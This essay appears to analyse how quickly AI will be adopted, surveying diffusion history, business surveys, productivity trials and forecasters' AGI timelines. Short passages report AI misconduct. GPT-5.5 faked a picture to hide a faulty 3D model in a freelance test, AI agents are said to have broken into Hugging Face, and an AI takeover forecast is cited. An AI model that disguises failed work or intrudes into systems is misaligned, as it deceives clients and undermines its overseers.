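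They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, they ask whether trials could be faster. The length of the lag then depends partly on whether people choose to reform these institutions, so anyone forecasting the lag has to forecast reform as well.

### Electric motors and other precedents

The usual precedent is the electrification of American factories. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

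In steam-powered factories, one engine drove all the machines in a building through shafts and belts, so owners arranged the machines around the shafts. Those who merely replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory in the order of production, which also required new ways of hiring and training. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, credit this new kind of factory for the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

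Economists have also measured how long technologies take to reach each country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. Newer technologies have generally spread faster, but with large exceptions.

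| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues fitted a trend to the whole period in which the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. Extended to 2025, it gives a lag of about eight years for something invented that year. Their trend for inventions since 1990 gives about 16 months, but it is based on only three technologies, all generations of mobile network. If the long-run trends for rich and developing countries are extended separately, rich countries would get the 2025 invention about two years later than developing countries, which is hard to believe and a good reason not to rely on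 any of these extrapolations.

The lags in the table also differ from deployment lags because they end when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. For mobile networks, the data include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

Measuring the lags from invention, when a technology is often crude, makes them look too long for estimating the deployment lag of a superintelligence. The lag for electric cars starts with a 1973 General Motors prototype, and drivers spent much of the next 37 years waiting for better batteries. A superintelligence's lag would start from a system that already worked, so that part of the delay would not recur. However, Fink and colleagues chose technologies that rich and poor countries eventually adopted widely, which keeps the average lag down by excluding inventions that never caught on.

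History shows that a better technology can go decades without the changes that make it worth having, even when its owners would profit from making them. It doesn't show how long the delay will be for AI, which differs from earlier technologies in ways that could shorten it. People reach AI models through phones and computers they already own. AI can also write much of the software that connects it to a firm's other systems, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory around it.

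### What slows adoption

Self-driving cars show how rare situations can hold up a product that works nearly all the time. AlphaZero learned to beat people at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million trips. A test fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would meet it about once every 2.7 years, while a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would meet it about every ten days. A company would learn faster with the larger fleet, but it can't responsibly put that many cars on the road until it has done much of the learning.

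Prospect, in an account of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, likewise attributes the long development of self-driving cars to the number of unusual situations on the road. Kapoor and colleagues now describe the cars as safer than human drivers but say people still resist them, so solving the reliability problem did not end the delay.

In medicine, the testing that regulators require can take longer than discovering the drug. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but their example of a bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. If a drug takes four years to find and eight to test and approve, an AI that finds it in a day cuts the wait for patients from twelve years to eight. Regulators can move faster in an emergency, and they authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome.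 But that trial could finish quickly because so many people were catching the disease. A trial of whether a drug prevents relapse within five years has to follow patients for five years, even if AI designed the drug.

Liability slows the use of AI even where no regulator has to approve it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited fake court cases generated by ChatGPT. Because lawyers are responsible for such errors, they have to check the AI's work. If a brief takes ten hours to write and four to check, an AI that drafts it in a minute saves about six hours. A more capable AI saves no more time until the lawyer, the insurer and the court trust it enough to accept less checking.

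Firms also have data and working knowledge that an AI lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the systems that choose what people see on social media. These systems learn from data by very general methods, but they also depend on business rules and other hand-written software that can run to about a million lines. The example is dated, since coding agents now write such software quickly, but an agent still can't look up what no one has written down, such as why a company makes an exception for one customer. METR estimates that familiarity with a project can make up to a tenfold difference in how long a task takes, which suggests how much this knowledge matters. Privacy rules may also stop hospitals from sharing their records with an AI company, so each hospital may have to repeat much of the same learning.

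An accurate tool can still fail because no one has reorganised the work around it. Epic, which makes medical records software, sells hospitals a model that warns staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's second version distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it much better than chance, but only 13–26% of its alerts are correct, mostly because sepsis is uncommon. If 2% of patients have sepsis, and a model detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, 86% of its alerts are false.

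*The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reviews 12 published cases of AI in clinics and describes how staff acknowledge AI alerts only to dismiss them, and work around the recommendations. It attributes this to hospitals not deciding who should act on an alert and who is accountable for ignoring it. Retraining staff would not solve the problem, because hospitals would have to change people's responsibilities, much as factories did when they adopted electricity.

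Physical construction limits the most ambitious uses of AI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that AI would improve very fast once it had automated AI research, but says almost nobody has worked out how long such AI would then need to build any particular technology. The one public example it gives is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double in size within weeks. Without the robots, building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers at first, which would enlarge the physical economy by a moderate factor, and that further growth will depend on robots that can replace those workers.

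How much a superintelligence could shorten the lag depends on how much of it is mental work. Suppose a use of AI would take ten years to adopt. Seven of those years are planning, programming and paperwork, which AI could do ten times as fast, and three are building work and trials, which it can't speed up. The lag would fall to 3.7 years. With only three years of mental work and seven of building and trials, it would fall to 7.3 years.

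### How the speed of adoption changes the date

Economists have described the spread of new technologies with an S-shaped curve since Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in 1957. A few people start early, most follow in the middle years and the most cautious come last. In the version that Fink and colleagues describe, if everyone who could use the technology eventually does,

share of potential users = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + k × t)),

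where t is the number of years since release, a sets the share at the start and k sets the speed. The share reaches half when a + k × t is zero, which is −a ÷ k years after release. A simpler way to think of k is that it makes the ratio of users to non-users grow by the same factor, e^k, every year.

Suppose a system becomes available at the start of 2030 and 1% of its potential users adopt it immediately. The ratio of users to non-users is then 1 to 99. If the ratio doubles every year, it reaches 1 to 1 after 6.6 years, in August 2036, so half of the potential users have adopted it by then. The table gives results for other speeds and starting shares.

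| Yearly growth in the ratio of users to non-users | Half, from 1% in 2030 | Half, from 5% in 2030 | Nine-tenths, from 1% in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 2034 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 2× | 2036 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 1.5× | 2041 | 2037 | 2046 |
| 1.15×, as for electric motors | 2062 | 2051 | 2078 |

The figures from David and Devine fit one such curve surprisingly well: the ratio of electric to other factory power grew by about 15% a year both before and after 1920. At that rate, a system released in 2030 would not reach half its potential users until the second half of the century. To go from 1% to half of them in ten years, Scott Alexander's median diffusion gap, the ratio of users to non-users would have to grow by about 60% a year. If companies first need two years to turn the system into a suitable product, every date in the table becomes two years later.

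An S-curve of adoption counts users but doesn't measure how much they use the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following an S-curve once the measure includes intensity of use. A law firm where one partner consults an AI once a month counts as a user, and so does a firm that has handed all its legal research to AI. Half of all firms could therefore be using a system well before it has half its eventual effect.

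### Why late effects do not imply late superintelligence

If a system can first do a job in year C and takes L years to deploy, its effects arrive in year C + L. The history of electric motors and the trouble with sepsis alerts are evidence about L. Even proof that hospitals need 15 years to adopt new systems would be no reason to expect superintelligence to be built later. A superintelligence built in 2030 with a 15-year lag would transform the economy in 2045, and so would one built in 2043 with a two-year lag.

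The normal-technology thesis does not depend on models being weak, so AI's recent proofs in mathematics do not refute it. People nevertheless treat disappointing models as support for a long lag. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that interest in the thesis surged after the release of GPT-5, apparently because the model had let people down, and calls this strange. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

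Narayanan and Kapoor doubt superintelligence for reasons separate from slow adoption. They consider the usual concept of it incoherent. They argue that what matters is the power to change the world, which people have always gained by using tools, now including AI. They expect AI to outperform people by as wide a margin as it does in chess on few real tasks. For example, they predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A forecasting tournament could disprove the first prediction without any business adopting AI.

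They also gave reasons in 2025 to doubt that AI methods would improve much faster. Researchers tend to crowd into popular ideas, and a study of more than a billion citations found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. METR later found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is evidence against such a limit, at least for well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues have better support for a narrower doubt, about whether AI can do open-ended AI research. When they had frontier agents try it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This bears directly on C, because the AI Futures Project's path to superintelligence requires AI that can do such research.

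Slow adoption could still delay superintelligence indirectly, by leaving developers with less experience as well as less revenue. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which progress depends on feedback between research and real use. Which account is more accurate probably depends on the skill. A laboratory can check its models' programs and proofs itself and test an AI researcher on its own research, but it can't learn how to run a hospital ward without a hospital. Slow adoption might therefore delay a system that is superhuman at virtually all mental tasks while barely slowing the automation of AI research.

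Some effects of AI don't depend on wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that its benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, which is reasonable for medicine or office work. But a laboratory can use its newest model to build the next one before any customer adopts it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be in public use. Even if the lag for the whole economy is decades, it could be close to zero for a few uses with very large effects.

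## What adoption data show, and where the lag is short

Four years after ChatGPT's launch, surveys can show how quickly today's AI is spreading. Their adoption figures for the United States alone range from 12% to 78%, mostly because the surveys count different things.

### Firms, workers and hours

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, and about 20,000 reply. It asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Between 19 October and 1 November 2026, 24.2% answered yes, 61.9% answered no and 13.9% did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes was between 17% and 20% from December to May, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

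The bureau has changed its question about AI use twice, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so older figures are much lower and can't be compared with newer ones. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", which an executive order now requires federal agencies to call ordinary AI. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose by 4.3 percentage points in the first survey with the new name, though nobody has established that the name caused the increase.

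About 18% of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). In the last survey before that change, 24.6% did. The ratio of users to non-users rose from about 0.22 to 0.33, or roughly 1.6-fold a year. If the ratio keeps growing at that rate, half of American firms will be using AI by early 2029. Electric motors spread far more slowly. But a firm can count as a user in the Census survey if a single employee has asked a chatbot for help, so this milestone would fall far short of AI doing half of all knowledge-work jobs, the point at which Scott Alexander's diffusion gap ends.

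Counting firms also gives a tiny shop the same weight as a bank. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of the workforce. By early October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. The share among the larger firms had been around 30% in February. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

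Surveys of executives and workers give different figures again.

| What is counted | Share | When | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 24% | October 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| The same, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Employees of firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
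| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who used it every day in the last week | 12% | November 2025 | Allen |

Differences in which firms each survey samples and whether it weights them by size seem to explain only part of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' 78%, though Allen thinks they are the main cause. Weighting the Census answers by employees raises the figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Much of the rest may come from how people understand the question. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms answering the Census may still think the question is about substantial use, as it originally was.

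Private surveys tend to give higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses had paid for an AI product by September 2026. But those data apparently come from customers of Ramp, a financial technology firm, who are unlikely to be typical. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 74% of small businesses used AI at least occasionally, over three times the Census figure for firms of that size.

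None of these numbers measures how much work AI does. Suppose that in a firm of 100 people, 40 each use AI for two hours a week. The firm counts as an adopter, and 40% of its workers count as users, but AI is involved in only 80 of its 4,000 weekly hours, or 2%. The share of work that people hand over to AI completely would be even smaller.

Actual use of AI does seem to be shallow. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. According to @IT's Japanese summary of the paper, *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% never did. In an Ipsos survey described in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*,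 half of small-business workers used AI, but only 6% of those users, or about 3% of all the workers, automated workflows with minimal human involvement. A Census survey of about 30,000 households in June 2025 found something similar at home: 57% of adults said that someone in the household had recently used AI, and 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

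Adoption can also stall for a few months and then resume. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, on the older and narrower Census question, and that use at the largest businesses had fallen sharply. Several private surveys also showed use levelling off. Use at large firms then rose by about ten percentage points between February and October 2026. Firms have also become better at predicting their own AI use. TechInformed, describing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

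### What customers pay for

Revenue is a better measure of how much people rely on AI, because a firm that uses it heavily pays more than one that tries it once. Mint put the industry's AI revenue at about $50 billion a year in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years by mid-2026. Few technologies have sold so fast, and such growth is hard to explain if businesses are mostly just experimenting.

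Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has also grown, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of this spending pays for research, so it is weaker evidence of use than revenue is.

AI sales can be strong even if the average firm makes only shallow use of AI, provided a minority of customers buy most of it. Software companies are the most likely heavy buyers, since they can give agents long tasks and test the results automatically. Revenue may also understate how fast use is growing, because prices are falling. If spending doubles while the price of a given level of performance falls to a tenth, customers could buy 20 times as much work of the old quality. In practice, they spend part of the money on better models.

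### Does AI make people more productive?

Workers generally think AI saves them time. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census data showing that 55% of workers use AI on the job. More than 30% of these users say it saves them one to two hours, and another 30% say three or four.

Such answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up, with newer tools, found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Neither trial tested the models of late 2026. The gap between programmers' believed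 and measured speed is a more durable finding than the speed estimates, because it concerns how people judge their own work.

Tests of whole tasks avoid that problem by judging the finished work. For GDPval, published in September 2025, OpenAI had professionals design realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a sales forecast. Experts then compared work by models and people without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching people in nearly every sector, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

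A few weeks later, the first results of the Remote Labor Index suggested that AI could do almost none of the paid freelance work in the test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*.

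Much of the difference comes from the tasks. GDPval gave models everything they needed in one prompt and mostly asked for documents. The freelance projects were often longer, and many required specialised software for drawing, sound or 3D models. But the index leaves out physical work and any job that involves talking to the client, so it may still overstate how well AI can do freelance work as a whole.

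Newer models have also exceeded the 2.5%. Fable 5 reached 16.1% in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The judges had scored only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Its developer has since released stronger models, so the current figure is probably higher.

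A rise in an AI's success rate from 2.5% to 16.1% can matter more to a client than it seems to. Suppose trying the AI costs almost nothing, but the client needs an hour to check the result of a project that would take a person 11.5 hours. At a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first saves an average of 0.3 hours of human work, which is less than the hour spent checking. At 16.1%, it saves 1.9 hours for the same hour of checking. Trying the AI first becomes worthwhile once the success rate exceeds 1 ÷ 11.5, or about 9%. A model could therefore improve for years with little effect on how people work and then become useful across many jobs within months.

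Checking can take much longer than an hour, though. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was still faulty, and a client could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Using another AI as the judge doesn't help yet, because it gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. People already complain about bad AI work. In a survey of 1,150 US workers that Jones describes, 40% said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work also suggests that late-2026 models still need close supervision.

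These gains have barely shown up across whole firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of the executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment. The average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%, which ordinary swings in the economy would hide in national statistics. Executives in the United States expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over 2026–2028, or just under 0.8% a year. That would add substantially to the usual growth of around 2%, but it is far less than people expect from superintelligence.

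Economists have a possible explanation for the weak results so far, which they call the J-curve. When firms adopt a technology that requires them to reorganise, productivity may fall at first while they train people and change their systems, and then rise above its old level. CBS News cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found this pattern in manufacturers adopting AI. The explanation is plausible, but a technology that never paid off would also produce weak early results. If the J-curve explanation is correct, firms that adopted AI early should be clearly ahead of similar firms by about 2028. PYMNTS found that 57% of small businesses with growing revenue used AI frequently, compared with 29% of those with flat revenue, but growing firms may have more money and reason to try new tools.

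Most of these firms' answers also predate the 2026 models. They are good evidence that businesses gained little from the AI of 2023–2025, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could do a whole job without supervision.

### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling unusually quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century to 1973. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

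The cost falls 75-fold a year when an ability is new, perhaps because the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium. Two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of fixed performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while running the newest models became more expensive. An economist commenting on Roodman and Bye's article suggested that some of the decline may also reflect investors' willingness to subsidise customers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the underlying cost of computing a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year.

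Suppose the first superintelligence costs $10,000 for work that a human expert would do for $1,000. It would match the expert's price after 11 months if prices fell 13-fold a year, or after 20 months if they fell fourfold a year. High running costs could therefore delay wide use by a year or two, but not by decades. This calculation assumes that customers don't need the newest model. Genewein and colleagues point out that they might in cyber-defence, where cheaper AI helps attackers as much as defenders, so both sides may have to keep buying the best available.

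Cheaper AI also reaches people who would never rent time in a data centre. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

But an AI's answer is only part of the cost of finished work. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article objected that open-ended work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that these costs are probably falling much more slowly. If a task costs $10 in AI fees and $40 in human checking, making the AI 13 times cheaper reduces the total only from $50 to $40.77. Once the AI is cheap, further savings have to come from making it reliable enough to need less checking.

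Because people reach AI through devices they already own, an AI company can deliver a new model to its existing customers within hours. Workers often start using AI without a plan from management. In the Ipsos survey, 19% said adoption at their organisation had come mostly from employees exploring tools on their own, while 11% said it had come from the organisation's direction. Use can therefore spread faster than workplaces change, since employees can try a chatbot by themselves but can't redesign their department. About one in ten respondents had been offered formal training, and 41% were unsure how AI applied to their business.

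AI can increasingly help with its own installation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that operates ordinary software through the screen, so it can fill in forms, update customer records, and install, test and troubleshoot programs. A firm with an old accounting system may therefore not need to replace it or pay programmers to connect it to the AI. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. That is rapid progress, but the model still fails a good share of such tasks, so it needs supervision on work such as payroll.

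Dario Amodei argues that adoption is fast but not instant. At the New Delhi summit, he said that even if the technology stopped improving, its economic impact could become much greater, "because it just takes time", according to The Core. He also said that use of Anthropic's models for coding in India had doubled in recent months. The data fit this view fairly well. Revenue and light use are growing much faster than they did for electricity, while reorganised workplaces and higher productivity remain rare.

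### AI companies as their own first users

The lag almost disappears when an AI company uses its own model. Its staff can start as soon as the model works well enough, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, without negotiating a contract, waiting for a launch or persuading a cautious buyer. They know the model's weaknesses and can adapt their tools to it, or train its successor to fit the work. The company can also afford the model before anyone else, since it pays only the running cost, not the premium that early customers pay.

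AI research is also unusually easy to reorganise around AI. Much of it is programming and experiments that a computer can score, and most of it involves no patients, courts or building permits. At OpenAI, many employees turn first to the model GPT-6.2 Sol for technical and non-technical work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

National surveys would not detect the automation of AI research. If the leading companies employed 10,000 researchers and engineers, they would be about 0.006% of an American workforce of about 170 million. AI could take over all of their work without changing any of the percentages in the table above. Low adoption elsewhere is therefore little evidence about how close AI research is to automation. Evidence from inside the companies is better. METR found that AI had already helped to speed up progress at Anthropic.

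AI companies face some obstacles when using their own models. OpenAI's coding agents still fail at most attempts to launch a training run, and researchers have to decide which of an agent's results to trust. But these are mostly limits on what the models can do, and a company that removes them can benefit the same day.

### Slow sales and the next round of scaling

An AI company cannot ignore the wider economy for long, because its customers and investors pay for its chips. According to Mint, JPMorgan Chase estimated in late 2025 that the AI industry would have to earn about $650 billion a year to justify the $5 trillion that big technology companies were expected to spend on infrastructure by 2030. Reaching that level from $50 billion a year would take a 13-fold increase, or growth of about 67% a year for five years. That is far slower than Anthropic's recent growth but very fast for a whole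 industry.

Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and had reached an annual rate of about $40 billion by autumn 2026. At that pace, the annual rate would reach $160 billion by autumn 2027 and $640 billion by autumn 2028. Anthropic alone would then be spending roughly as much on compute as JPMorgan thought the whole industry needed to earn. Unless its sales are extraordinarily high or its backers extraordinarily patient, its spending will have to grow more slowly.

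Falling prices speed up adoption but make the problem worse for the companies. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that customers have little reason to stay loyal when a rival may soon offer something better and cheaper, so a lead in capability may not last long enough to earn large profits. A company can escape this by continually selling newer models, but then it has to keep paying for the next one.

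However, Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in further scaling. A thousand companies that each spent $650 million a year on AI would provide the whole $650 billion, even if no small firm used it. What the largest customers spend is therefore a better guide to whether slow adoption will delay superintelligence than the share of firms that use AI.

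The timing of sales matters as much as the amount. If sales disappoint in 2027, while people still do most AI research, companies would have to cut back on the compute they need to automate it. That could delay superintelligence by years, as in the earlier worked example. If sales disappoint only after AI has taken over the research, companies could use the chips that customers no longer pay for to run their own experiments, for as long as they could cover their electricity bills and debts.

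## Which dates forecasters give and how their forecasts have fared

Forecasters' dates for AI that can match or replace people at most kinds of work range from 2027 to 2098. The earliest dates come from people who build frontier AI or study it full-time, and the latest come from surveys, which often use stricter definitions.

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis said in February that AGI might arrive within five years. By October he expected it within two to three, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks that at the present pace AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz.

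The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains that the group did not publish its latest results, collected in December 2024, until September 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews ran a much smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone submit a forecast and then combine the answers.

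| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Date or probability | Energy, regulation and adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Assumes no deliberate slowdown; allows for shortages; adoption not needed |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| Legg | Nov 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | Not stated |
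| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Within 2–3 years | Not stated |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months | Assumes the present pace continues |
| Cybernews survey, in Playtech | Oct 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | 66% of respondents say it exists or will within five years | Not stated |
| Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Allows for a compute shortage; forecasts adoption separately |
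| Metaculus and Manifold, in AI Futures Project | Dec 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 | Nothing assumed away |
| Superforecasters, in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* | Apr–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Nothing assumed away; needs release and recognition |
| Experts, in the same survey | Apr–May 2026 | As above | 2050 | As above |
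| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Adoption not needed |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | Adoption not needed |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 apply only if the milestone is reached before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. For that expert, the overall chance of reaching it by 2050 is therefore 40% (80% × 50%). The experts gave a 75% chance that, if it comes this century, it comes by 2065. That makes the overall chance 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% in about 2057.

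Few forecasters give a date for superintelligence itself. Sentinel's median forecast was 2039. In the Cybernews survey, 6% of researchers said superintelligence already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% thought it would take more than 25. The survey had only 103 respondents, so each percentage could be off by several points.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. That was the forecasters' most likely year, and their medians were later. The two can differ by years. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and less to each later year, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures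 its writers expected.

The group has published four major revisions since then.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 | First published forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: mid-2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster |
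| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027 | Automated Coder: January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The move to later dates in December 2025 came more from fixing the model than from new evidence. The old version had assumed that each gain in software efficiency would be no harder to find than the last, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was then mid-2032, and he expected superintelligence about two years later, which would put it in about 2034.

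By April 2026 AI agents had improved faster than the group expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) included three new models and a revised METR test. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

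The new doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. The best models' 80% horizon that April was about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon would take 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate, while reaching a one-year horizon would take 10.4 doublings, or about 42 months at the new rate. Of the 24 months saved, 18 come from the faster doubling and six from the lower requirement. Kokotajlo's published date moved by only about 18 months because his model already assumed that doublings would speed up.

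In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had chosen the inputs for all three, however, which makes the agreement less impressive, and Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The group's members also differed greatly in how sure they were. Lifland and colleagues report an 80% range of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

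In August 2026, Lifland's median forecast was back at about 2030, where it had been in April 2025, though for a slightly easier milestone. Then METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027, a larger change than all the new models of early 2026 had caused. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50%.

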